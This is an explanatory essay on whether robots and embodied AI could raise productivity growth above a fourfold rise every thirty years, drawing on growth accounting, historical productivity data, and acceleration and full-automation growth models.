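# Can robots and embodied AI push productivity growth above a fourfold rise every thirty years?

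## What the claim says and how growth is measured

Labour productivity is the amount an economy produces per hour worked. In rich countries it has tended to rise by roughly 2 percent a year, and over generations that growth accounts for most of the gain in material living standards. Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a self-driving vehicle or a humanoid robot. Some forecasters expect it to make productivity grow several times faster than it ever has over a sustained period. One claimed benchmark for the historical pace is a fourfold rise every thirty years, or 4.7 percent a year.

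Seba, Dorr and Libby make a strong version of the claim in *Near-zero cost labor*, an essay on humanoid robots for the think tank RethinkX. They think robots will probably perform as much total labour as humans by the end of the 2030s, and that "economic productivity will explode worldwide" during the 2040s. They argue that the number of available workers limits every economy, and that robots would remove this limit by pushing the cost of labour toward zero and increasing its supply at least tenfold and perhaps a thousandfold. They say countries that commit fully to humanoid robots could grow by more than 10 percent a year by the early 2030s and 100 percent a year by the late 2030s.

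In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas answer "Probably not." They call growth above 10 percent a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, and say even that would be massive. They have bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They say that AI capabilities are already exploding, and that an ordinary textbook growth model will produce explosive growth given the right numbers. But they doubt that all the conditions such a model needs will hold at once. These include fast automation across the whole economy and continued high spending on the things that machines make cheap.

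These two positions overlap less than they seem to. Moll and Imas write about AI in general and about total output, and they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Seba and colleagues write about robots and place the explosion in productivity itself in the 2040s, mostly beyond the period that Moll and Imas discuss. The two positions conflict directly over the 2030s.

Others make the claim conditional. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that once AI can do the cognitive work of humans, robots will proliferate, and that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) takes a middle position in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He considers faster growth distinctly possible, but expects the tasks that machines still cannot do to delay the large gains.

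### Output, hours and robots

Output is the inflation-adjusted value of the finished goods and services an economy produces in a year, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). "Productivity" on its own means output per hour worked. The growth rate of output is roughly the growth rate of total hours worked plus the growth rate of productivity. If hours grow by 1 percent and productivity by 2 percent, output grows by about 3 percent.

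The fourfold figure may have started as a confusion between productivity and total output. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* cites numbers collated by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the world economy has doubled about every 15 years since the Second World War, or quadrupled every thirty. But that is growth in total output, and some of it came from a larger population.

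Robots widen the gap between the measures, because statisticians count a robot as capital, like a lorry or a building, and don't include its working time in the hours worked. Suppose ten people in a warehouse ship 1,000 parcels an hour, or 100 parcels per human hour. If robots replace eight of them and the warehouse still ships 1,000 parcels an hour, productivity rises fivefold, to 500 parcels per human hour, with no increase in output. Whether the country gets richer depends on what the eight people do next and on what the robots cost. If no human hours are left, output per hour has no meaning, which is one reason why forecasts of full automation usually use output instead.

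### Compounding

Steady growth multiplies a quantity by (1 + rate) each year, so small differences in the annual rate lead to large differences in the quantity after thirty years.

| Annual growth | Multiple after thirty years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 1.6 | 47 |
| 2.2 percent | 1.9 | 32 |
| 4.7 percent | 4 | 15 |
| 10 percent | 17 | 7 |
| 30 percent | about 2,600 | 2.6 |

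US output per hour has grown at about 2.2 percent a year since 1947, less than half the rate needed for a fourfold rise every thirty years. Moll and Imas call the fourfold pace massive. They point out that being twice as rich in fifteen years sounds like a great deal but takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. They advise first asking how much richer people will be at some date, then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubled every year for thirty years would end up about a billion times its original size, so forecasts of annual doubling can only describe a short burst.

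The meaning of Musk's remarks to a G20 meeting in 2026 depends on whether he was describing a one-time increase or an annual growth rate. He estimated that AI could enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30 percent, adding some $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year, and that robots on top of AI could enlarge it more than tenfold, according to *AI+機械人丨馬斯克料全球經濟增長逾10倍 機械人生產力是人類5倍*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. A single 30 percent increase is less than the United States gains in fifteen years of ordinary growth, whereas 30 percent a year for thirty years is the bottom row of the table. The tenfold figure is just as unclear, since it means growth of 8 percent a year if it takes thirty years and 26 percent a year if it takes ten.

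### Where productivity growth comes from

Economists split productivity growth into a part that comes from more equipment and a part that does not. They start from a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one, called Cobb-Douglas, is

Y = T × K^a × H^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital (machinery, buildings and software), H is hours of human work and T is total factor productivity, or TFP. The exponent a is the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. In their survey of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, put it at about one third and roughly constant through the history of the developed world. Dividing both sides by hours and converting to growth rates gives the growth-accounting identity:

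growth of output per hour = TFP growth + capital share × growth of capital per hour

Growth in capital per hour is called capital deepening. TFP growth is the growth in output that remains after accounting for hours and capital, so it includes the effects of better methods and organisation, as well as measurement errors. A firm that buys robots adds to its capital, and if it then rearranges its warehouse so that the same robots move more goods, the improvement adds to TFP.

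If TFP grows by 1 percent a year and capital per hour by 3 percent, with a capital share of one third, output per hour grows by 1 + (1/3 × 3) = 2 percent, close to the familiar rate. If a boom in robot-building then lifts the growth of capital per hour to 10 percent a year, with TFP growth unchanged, output per hour grows by 1 + (1/3 × 10), or about 4.3 percent. That is still short of the 4.7 percent needed for a fourfold rise in thirty years, which would require capital per hour to grow by about 11 percent a year. After thirty years at that rate, each hour of work would use around 25 times as much capital to produce four times as much output. The economy would need about six times as much capital per unit of output, and would have to save enough to build and maintain it.

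The weak assumption in that calculation is that capital's share of income stays at one third. If robots took over so much work that two thirds of income went to capital, the same 10 percent capital deepening would yield productivity growth of 1 + (2/3 × 10), or about 7.7 percent. Whether the share would rise that much depends on how well machines can substitute for people.

### Substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, and buyers respond by using 2 percent more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. Trammell and Korinek illustrate an elasticity of zero with bicycle frames and wheels. A workshop with 100 frames and 200 wheels can build 100 bicycles, and another 1,000 wheels would not let it build any more.

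Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and an elasticity of 1 is the dividing line. Suppose machines and people start out equally important in an economy, and the number of machines then grows 100-fold while the number of people stays the same. Output rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2, and tenfold if it is 1, which is the Cobb-Douglas case. If the elasticity is 0.5, output almost doubles, and adding more machines can never take it past double because the shortage of people limits it. As machines multiply, the capital share rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

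Evidence from today's economy suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is no greater than 1, the value Trammell and Korinek (2023) adopt as an upper limit in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their survey. Nearly all of that evidence comes from machines that need people to run them. A robot that could do any physical job would be more like an extra worker than an extra tool. Past estimates are therefore a poor guide to its effects, which leaves room for the optimists' argument.

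The same reasoning applies to tasks. A weak link is a task that production requires, so it limits output when other tasks become cheap. For example, a robot crew that could build a house in a day would still have to wait for the building inspector.

### What would count as a break

People who predict a break with the historical rate may mean any of three outcomes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

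The most modest version of the claim is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, after which growth returns to its old rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, amounting to half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. Spread over thirty years, that adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth. A one-time rise can look like a lasting increase in growth while it is under way. If robots raised productivity by 30 percent over ten years, on top of ordinary growth of 2.2 percent a year, productivity would grow by about 4.9 percent a year for that decade, faster than the fourfold pace. Growth would then drop back, and productivity would be 2.5 times its starting level after thirty years.

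A larger change would be growth above the fourfold pace, with productivity rising by more than 4.7 percent a year for decades. Trammell and Korinek's precedent for a lasting increase is the Industrial Revolution, which raised global growth from near zero to just over 2 percent a year. A single round of replacing workers with robots would not be enough to sustain the faster pace, because something has to keep improving or multiplying at the higher rate.

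Growth that keeps accelerating is more radical still. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that build robots and also get better at it, so that their number doubles in one year and triples in the next. They distinguish a path on which the growth rate rises without limit from one on which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Physics rules out infinite output and endless growth of any kind, but an economy could follow such a path for a while, until land, energy or some other input runs short. The early decades might look unremarkable. Growth of 2.2 percent for a decade, then 4.4 percent, then 8.8 percent multiplies output by 4.4 over thirty years, close to the roughly fourfold rise from steady growth of 4.7 percent. The fourth decade would be very different if growth kept accelerating.

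A productivity explosion is a rise in productivity growth to several times its historical rate, sustained for years. Steady growth at a very high rate would qualify, as would growth that had accelerated far enough, but a 19 percent gain in the level of productivity would not.

Robots affect productivity growth mainly by substituting for workers, since machines that can replace people in most tasks would stop the supply of workers from limiting output. Growth accounts record added robots as capital deepening, and its contribution to growth depends on the capital share and on how quickly an economy can build machines. The timing depends on diffusion lags, the years between a technology working and its becoming common enough to move national figures. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited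 settings, but compete with people on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks.

A slow start also raises the growth rate an economy needs later. If productivity grows at 2.2 percent a year for the first ten years, a fourfold rise within thirty years requires 6 percent a year for the remaining twenty. If the slow period lasts twenty years, growth must average 10 percent a year over the last ten.

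## What the historical record shows about the fourfold figure

At its post-war average rate, output per hour in US businesses outside farming takes about 64 years to rise fourfold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts that rate at 2.2 percent a year from early 1947 to the third quarter of 2026. Output per hour rose about 5.6-fold over that period, whereas quadrupling every thirty years would have raised it almost 40-fold.

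Productivity growth in earlier decades also fell short of a fourfold rise in thirty years. The economist Robert Gordon (2018) found that output per hour for the whole US economy grew 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.75 percent from 1970 to 2006 and 0.97 percent from 2006 to 2016. Gordon's article for the IMF (2016) puts growth between 1890 and 1920 more than a percentage point below the 1920–70 rate. Output per hour did rise fourfold between 1920 and 1970, but that took fifty years. No thirty-year stretch within that period accounts for the whole rise, because productivity grew quickly in the 1920s and was still growing after the Second World War. According to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, an article from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, US productivity has risen about ninefold since 1900. If it had risen fourfold every thirty years, the total increase would have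 been more than 300-fold.

The United States has reached the fourfold pace for a few years at a time. In *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014) compiled output, employment and working hours for 13 countries and found that US output per hour grew by around 5 percent a year after 1933. Some of this was a rebound from the Great Depression, when productivity had fallen for about five years. They also credit a cluster of new products, a surge in private research and heavy spending on roads. Growth slowed over the following two decades.

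Bergeaud and colleagues' figures for the years before the First World War show the productivity leader growing slowest, a pattern that recurs throughout the record. Britain, then the leader, had productivity growth of 0.7 percent a year, compared with about 1.6 percent in the United States and the euro area and 2.5 percent in Japan, which was far behind. Many of these early numbers are uncertain, and the researchers had to reconstruct data for some countries within borders that did not exist at the time, but they consider the large differences reliable. Their database, the Long Term Productivity project, now covers 23 countries.

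### Where output per hour has come close to a fourfold rise

The fastest sustained growth has come in countries that were catching up with richer ones. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates output per hour for the whole world since 1800. It measures output as net domestic product, which is GDP minus the wear on machines and buildings. Using net domestic product instead of GDP makes little difference to long-run trends. The three fastest cases are Europe between 1950 and 1990, East Asia over the same years, and East Asia since 1990. The table converts these growth rates, and those from Gordon and from Bergeaud and colleagues, into thirty-year multiples.

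| Economy and period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year | Multiple in thirty years | Years to rise fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1890 to First World War | 0.7 | 1.2 | 199 |
| United States, 1920–1970 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 50 |
| United States, 1970–2006 | 1.75 | 1.7 | 80 |
| Europe, 1950–1990 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 41 |
| East Asia, 1950–1990 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 38 |
| East Asia, 1990–2025 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 32 |
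| World, 1950–1990 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 67 |
| World, 1990–2025 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 78 |

East Asia has grown at almost the fourfold pace since 1990. Andreescu and colleagues attribute most of that growth to China, and most of the region's earlier growth to Japan. Since these figures are regional averages, both countries probably exceeded the fourfold pace during their best decades.

Western Europe's best thirty years also came close to a fourfold rise. Bergeaud (2024), in *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity*, calculates that output per hour in the euro area has risen 18.8-fold since 1890, or about 2.2 percent a year, the same as the post-war American rate. Most of the gains came between 1950 and 1980, when consumption per person tripled while working time fell by 400 hours, according to Bergeaud's slides for the same conference. Output per hour therefore probably rose somewhat more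 than threefold. Since 1995, GDP per person in the euro area has grown by only 1.1 percent a year.

Catching up is easier than leading because copying a method costs less than inventing it. In 1950 output per hour in Japan and every European country in the Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat study was below 75 percent of the American level. These countries could adopt machines and methods already in wide use in the United States, and they raised education levels. They also had many farm workers who could move to more productive jobs. The study cites an estimate that agriculture's shrinking share of employment added about 0.5 percentage points a year to French productivity growth between 1960 and 1979, compared with 0.1 points in Britain and the United States.

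Catching up was not automatic. Japan's catch-up stopped well short of American productivity, and Bergeaud and colleagues link this to rigid markets. In sub-Saharan Africa, where the gap is widest, Andreescu and colleagues found growth of only 0.5 percent a year from 1950 to 1990 and 1.2 percent since.

Current output levels show why a frontier economy is in a different position. Andreescu and colleagues put world output per hour at about €16 in 2025, and output per hour in the United States, Germany, France and Sweden at €55 to €60. A fourfold rise from the world average would give €64, slightly more than the richest large countries already produce, so most of the methods needed for it already exist somewhere. A fourfold rise in the United States would mean more than €220 an hour, a level no country has reached and that the United States therefore could not achieve by copying others.

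Catch-up growth is still a useful precedent in one respect, because it shows that companies, workers and governments can reorganise an economy fast enough to raise productivity by 4 percent a year or more for decades if better methods are ready to adopt. If robots gave the frontier economies a large stock of proven but unused methods, those economies would be in a position somewhat like Japan's in 1950. However, they would first have to develop the methods, whereas the ones Japan adopted already existed.

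### World output and the fifteen-year doubling

Robin Hanson's fifteen-year doubling time for total world output, equivalent to a fourfold rise every thirty years, is too fast for most of the period since 1900. In the data from his *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), world output grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000, or about threefold every thirty years. Doubling every fifteen years would have produced roughly 100-fold growth over the century.

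Growth in more recent periods has also been slower than the estimate. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an essay for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. That is 3.7 percent a year, or a threefold rise in thirty years. Tom Davidson's summary of a later report for Open Philanthropy gives average growth of about 3 percent a year since 1900, or a 2.4-fold rise in thirty years.

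Population growth accounts for much of the difference between these rates and productivity growth. Roodman notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Andreescu and colleagues estimate that output per hour grew by 2.1 percent a year between 1950 and 1990. Together, these rates add up to a little over 4 percent a year at the peak, so total output could come close to doubling every fifteen years while productivity grew at less than half the rate needed to quadruple in thirty. As population growth slows, matching the post-war growth of total output would require much faster productivity growth than the world had then.

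Even the world's productivity growth includes much catching up. Andreescu and colleagues estimate that output per hour has risen about 24-fold since 1800, and conclude that it has never grown faster than 1.5 to 2 percent a year worldwide over long periods. If output per hour had quadrupled every thirty years, that rise would have taken less than seventy years.

### Fast industries in a slow economy

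Individual technologies have improved far faster than any country's productivity. Hanson cites estimates that computer hardware doubled every one to two years for several decades. Even a two-year doubling time gives a 33,000-fold improvement over thirty years. National output per hour grew far more slowly, because computers are a small part of what people produce and buy.

A collection of papers from the Cato Institute puts the industries that produce information technology at 2.5 percent of US output over the post-war period. Yet those industries account for most of the country's total factor productivity growth since the slowdown of the 1970s. A sector of that size would have to raise its productivity by about 40 percent a year to add one percentage point to national growth. At the fourfold pace, it would add about 0.1 points.

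Falling prices can further reduce a successful sector's share of spending. The economist William Nordhaus, whose research the Gulf News column describes, found that games, films, computers and similar products made up a shrinking share of spending because they were becoming so cheap. A growing share went to things like food and housing, where productivity rises slowly.

Farming has affected national productivity mainly through the workers it released. When fewer people can grow the food, the rest can produce other things, which adds to the economy's output. The gain runs out once few farm workers are left. Bergeaud and colleagues note that Britain, with only 22 percent of its workers in agriculture in 1870, had less to gain from this shift than the United States or Germany, where the share was about half.

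US manufacturing productivity, like that of the whole economy, has grown more slowly than fourfold every thirty years, even though factories have used industrial robots for decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that it has grown 2.0 percent a year since 1987, which amounts to a 1.8-fold rise over thirty years. The robots used in that period did a narrow range of tasks, so this is weak evidence about machines that could do most physical work.

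Hanson draws a similar conclusion in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each account for a small part of the economy, so a revolution in any one of them would have little effect on total growth. Hanson expects a large acceleration only from something that relieves the shortage of human time and attention, since wages make up about two thirds of income. On this reasoning, to cause such an acceleration robots would have to work on building sites, in kitchens and in hospitals as well as in factories.

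### Steady growth or a history of acceleration

Extrapolations of growth depend heavily on the period chosen. Growth in the leading economies has been steady for well over a century, and Bergeaud's slides describe US growth per person as a remarkably constant 2 percent a year. Over several thousand years, though, growth has sped up enormously. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, finds that the growth rate of the world economy has risen roughly in line with its size. Extending the shorter record suggests that US productivity will roughly double in thirty years, while someone who extends the longer one may expect growth faster than any in history.

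Hanson treats the long record as a few periods of steady growth, or growth modes, separated by rare jumps. Each mode has its own doubling time. Hanson's simplest model adds together several quantities that each grow steadily, so a small but fast-growing part of the economy eventually outgrows the rest and determines the overall growth rate. In this model the hunting economy doubled every 230,000 years, the farming economy every 860 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. The model also requires a mode with a 58-year doubling time, starting around 1730, which Hanson finds hard to interpret and which seems only to smooth the change from farming to industry.

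The model fits the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. A smoothly accelerating curve, which Hanson fitted for comparison, has an average error of 10 percent and reaches infinite output in 2004.

Hanson prefers a second model, in which the modes can help or hinder one another. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is simple addition. The new mode replaces the old one abruptly if a is greater than 1, and very gradually if a is near zero. Hanson's best fit gives a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. This difference may be because farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming improved each other's methods.

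This second model gives industry an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years and predicts that industry's contribution overtakes farming's in 2020. At that point the economy's growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.7 percent a year, and still rising. Hanson fitted the model in 2000, and growth since then has fallen well short of it, with world output growing by about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

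Hanson's forecast of another jump assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones. In the preferred model, each new growth mode doubled more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, so the next would have a doubling time of about two weeks. The simpler model gives a doubling time anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. Some methods date the transition to 2067 or 2075, and others to 1976 or 1996, which have already passed.

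According to the later IEEE Spectrum article, past jumps sped up growth by a factor of 60 to 250. Applying that factor to a fifteen-year doubling time gives new doubling times of three weeks to three months, somewhat longer than the week to a month that Hanson states there. Either way, the forecast is based on only two economic transitions, the arrival of farming and of industry. Hanson also counts the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, but that was not economic growth, and two cases are very little evidence for estimating the size or date of a third.

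### Roodman's model

Roodman's model has no separate modes. The growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BCE, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

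One would expect B to be above zero because ideas, unlike tools or land, can be used by everyone at once. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose that in one generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6. This tripling raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth would not have accelerated like this if technology had improved at a fixed rate regardless of investment, as it does in many textbook models.

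Roodman also added random shocks, to allow for events such as plagues and wars, and ran 10,000 simulated histories forward from 2019. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range for the median of plus or minus 16 years. In the model, an explosion was almost certain by the end of the century. Roodman does not believe output will become infinite, because the time new methods take to spread is enough to prevent it, and resources may also run short. Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the essay, shows that adding natural resources to the model allows an explosion to turn into a collapse. Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could go in very different directions.

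The model fits long-run history better than it fits the modern period. Roodman tested it by fitting it only to data up to a given date and comparing its simulations with what came next. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than about 90 percent of the simulated values, so the industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model predicts. All four readings since 1990 were low compared with the simulations.

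Leaving out the shocks, the growth rate in a model like this equals 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left before the explosion. With 28 years left in 2019, this rough calculation gives growth of about 6.5 percent a year, well above the actual rate.

An earlier projection of the same type failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when population would become infinite. Population growth began to slow eight years later. Korotayev also finds in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* that simple accelerating curves describe world population and output very accurately, but only up to the 1970s.

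### How much the old data can support

Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so these series estimate it from population. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with an estimated 4 million people, multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year each. Hanson's series uses data from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who derived output from population estimates and an assumed relationship between population growth and income. AI Impacts also used DeLong's data, so its finding and Hanson's are not independent evidence.

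*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) tests the hypothesis that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel found that the population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE in an influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeological datasets, which Garfinkel considers better grounded, were weakly at odds with the hypothesis. Growth certainly increased around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel concluded that a single transition explains the evidence at least as well as a long history of acceleration. Garfinkel adds that significant ignorance remains overall.

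The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Garfinkel that the estimates for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to be of much use. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for the year 1 would erase the apparent acceleration over that period. But he argued that people who discard unreliable data should mostly return to what they thought before, and that steady acceleration is the simpler starting assumption. A model with three separate growth rates has more parameters, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. The data since 1500 are more reliable, and he thinks they show growth speeding up continuously.

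That last argument is weaker than it looks, because one transition spread over several centuries would also produce a long, continuous rise in the growth rate, as Hanson's gradual change from farming to industry does. The data since 1500 cannot distinguish such a transition from a permanent tendency to accelerate unless growth keeps accelerating after the transition ends, which it has not done so far.

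In the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to output, which means a B of 1. Rejecting that value does not rule out runaway growth, he argued, because any B above zero leads to it, only at a different speed. He added that a history of sudden jumps is not necessarily reassuring, because Hanson's version of it also predicts a dramatic change. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, called the old data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

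A more basic difficulty for the fourfold figure is that the long record of acceleration largely reflects population growth and contains little information about output per hour. Before about 1800, most people lived close to subsistence, and growth in world output was mostly growth in population. Andreescu and colleagues do estimate output per hour, but their estimates begin in 1800. They find that world productivity growth rose from 1.1 percent a year from 1800 to 1910 to 1.9 percent from 1910 to 1950 and 2.1 percent from 1950 to 1990, and has been 1.8 percent since.

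One explanation for both the acceleration and its end is that larger populations had more ideas, which allowed them to feed still more people. In his summary of the evidence, Davidson dates the end of this loop to around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Under this explanation, growth could speed up again if machines took the place of the missing people. Other theories in the same summary treat the industrial revolution as a one-off change in how people produced things, which gives less reason to expect another acceleration. We cannot tell from the historical data which explanation is right, so the case for another acceleration depends on what the machines can do.

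Nordhaus looked for signs that a break was already under way. Besides the share of spending on digital products, he checked whether US productivity was accelerating, whether the price of investment goods was falling ever faster relative to wages, and whether capital was growing rapidly relative to output. He found that none of these three was happening. Capital's share of income was rising modestly, and software and other information assets were a growing part of the capital stock but still only 6 or 7 percent of it. If those two trends continued, a break would be many decades away.

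The ratio of capital to output is the most important measure for robots, because a boom in robot-building would have to show up there as a rapidly growing stock of machines. Of the other measures, workers' share of income has moved furthest in the direction that an approaching break would require. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7 percent in US nonfarm businesses, the lowest since the series began in 1947. However, productivity growth since late 2019 has been only 0.1 percentage points above its long-run average.

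## Growth models in which machines replace all human labour

In the standard growth model, more machines cannot raise productivity fourfold by themselves, because the people who work with them become scarce. Dividing the Cobb-Douglas formula, Y = T × K^a × H^(1−a), by hours of human work gives

output per hour = T × (capital per hour)^a

If total factor productivity (T) is constant and the capital share (a) is one third, doubling capital per hour raises output per hour by only 26 percent. A fourfold rise in output per hour takes six doublings, or 64 times as much capital per hour. The required multiple is 4^(1/a), so it falls to 32 if the capital share is 0.4.

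No economy could maintain that much capital. Suppose a country starts with capital worth 2.5 years of output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. With 64 times the capital and four times the output, its capital would be worth 40 years of output, and replacing what wore out each year would cost twice what the country produced. If the capital share were 0.4 rather than one third, quadrupling output would require less capital, but replacement would still take the country's entire output. With a share of one third, a country that saved half its income indefinitely would eventually have eight times as much capital per hour worked but only twice the output per hour.

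In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses laptops to illustrate the problem. Handing out good laptops around the world would make people more productive at first, but eventually there would be nobody left to use another one.

### An economy that can build workers

Robots that could do every task would remove this shortage, because the economy could build its own workers. Suppose R is the number of hours that robots work, and E is all other capital, such as buildings, vehicles and tools. Production becomes

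Y = T × E^a × (H + R)^(1−a)

Once robots do nearly all the work, human hours (H) hardly matter. A country can then double its output by building a copy of every factory, along with the robots to staff it. Returns to capital no longer diminish, and output is proportional to the total capital stock K, which now includes the robots:

Y = A × K

Economists call this the AK model. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes it as a Cobb-Douglas function in which the exponent on capital is 1. A is output per unit of capital, so 1/A is the capital-output ratio. Each year the economy adds its savings to the capital stock and loses some capital to wear. Dividing both by the size of the stock gives the growth rate of capital, and therefore of output:

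growth = saving rate ÷ capital-output ratio − depreciation rate

The table uses a capital-output ratio of 2.5 and depreciation of 5 percent.

| Saving rate, percent of output | Annual growth, percent | Multiple in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 30 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 15 | 66 |

These rates are for total output. Productivity would grow just as fast if people kept working the same number of hours, and faster if their hours fell.

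Full automation therefore does not guarantee fast growth. A country that saved 20 percent of its output would grow at 3 percent a year, about the world's average since 1900. Unlike the world economy in that period, it could sustain this rate without any improvement in technology, and saving more would permanently raise its growth rate.

Steady growth in the AK model depends on the exponent on capital being exactly 1. If it were slightly lower, growth from machines alone would fade, and if it were slightly higher, growth would accelerate. Davidson criticises many growth models for relying on such exact values. He finds an exponent of 1 more plausible, since doubling every factory, machine and worker ought to double output. But this argument applies only to inputs that an economy can copy, which excludes land.

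Another objection is that robots, unlike a growing population, add output without adding consumers. If the number of robots doubles, the same people have to find a use for twice as much output, and without new technology it will consist of the same kinds of goods as before. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, accept that this makes very fast growth harder. But they argue that output could still grow many times over without new inventions, because that is what it would take to give everyone the living standards of their country's richest residents.

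### How the cost of robots changes the result

The table holds the capital-output ratio fixed at 2.5, but the ratio would depend on what robots cost. If a machine that replaces one worker is cheap, a given amount of capital produces more, and the same saving rate brings faster growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the size of this effect from US output, employment and capital in 2019. Leaving out depreciation, they find

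growth = 1,262 × saving rate × c^(−0.7)

where c is the cost in dollars of a machine that does the work of one average worker. This is the AK formula again, with a capital-output ratio of c^0.7 / 1,262. The next table applies it to several costs, with depreciation of 5 percent.

| Cost per worker replaced | Capital-output ratio | Growth if the economy saves 20 percent | Saving needed for the fourfold pace |
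|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0.7 | 25 percent | 6 percent |
| $50,000 | 1.5 | 8 percent | 15 percent |
| $100,000 | 2.5 | 3 percent | 24 percent |
| $200,000 | 4.1 | about zero | 39 percent |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at $15,000 and, like Davidson, define explosive growth as 30 percent a year. With that value of c, and ignoring depreciation, a saving rate of 20 percent is just enough to reach explosive growth. According to Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, the electrification of Britain and the United States would have taken seven years at that pace instead of seventy.

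The $15,000 covers only computing. It is based on the price of AI chips and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. The high-end estimate is ten times larger, which would raise the cost to $150,000 and cut growth, after depreciation, from 25 percent a year to about 1 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the robot's body, but mention that an advanced industrial robot costs about $100,000. They expect both costs to fall, and estimate that the price of computing halves every two and a half years.

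A robot's price per unit of work matters more than its purchase price. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a robot running almost around the clock could work five times as many hours as a full-time employee. A $100,000 humanoid as capable as a person would then cost $20,000 per worker replaced, and an economy that saved 20 percent of its income would grow by about 20 percent a year. But heavy use would wear the robot out sooner. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, robots make up about 70 percent of the capital stock. If they lasted only three years, average depreciation would be about 25 percent a year and the growth would disappear.

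Short hardware lifetimes are a problem for the computing estimate too. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that with depreciation of 30 percent a year, an economy would have to save 40 percent of its output to grow by 30 percent a year. They treat this as a pessimistic case, but they assume the hardware runs for three years when they estimate chip costs, so this case is probably closer to what their model implies.

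Construction delays reduce growth less. If investment took a little over three years to respond to saving, growth of 30 percent a year would drop to about 19 percent, which is still four times the annual rate needed for a fourfold rise in thirty years.

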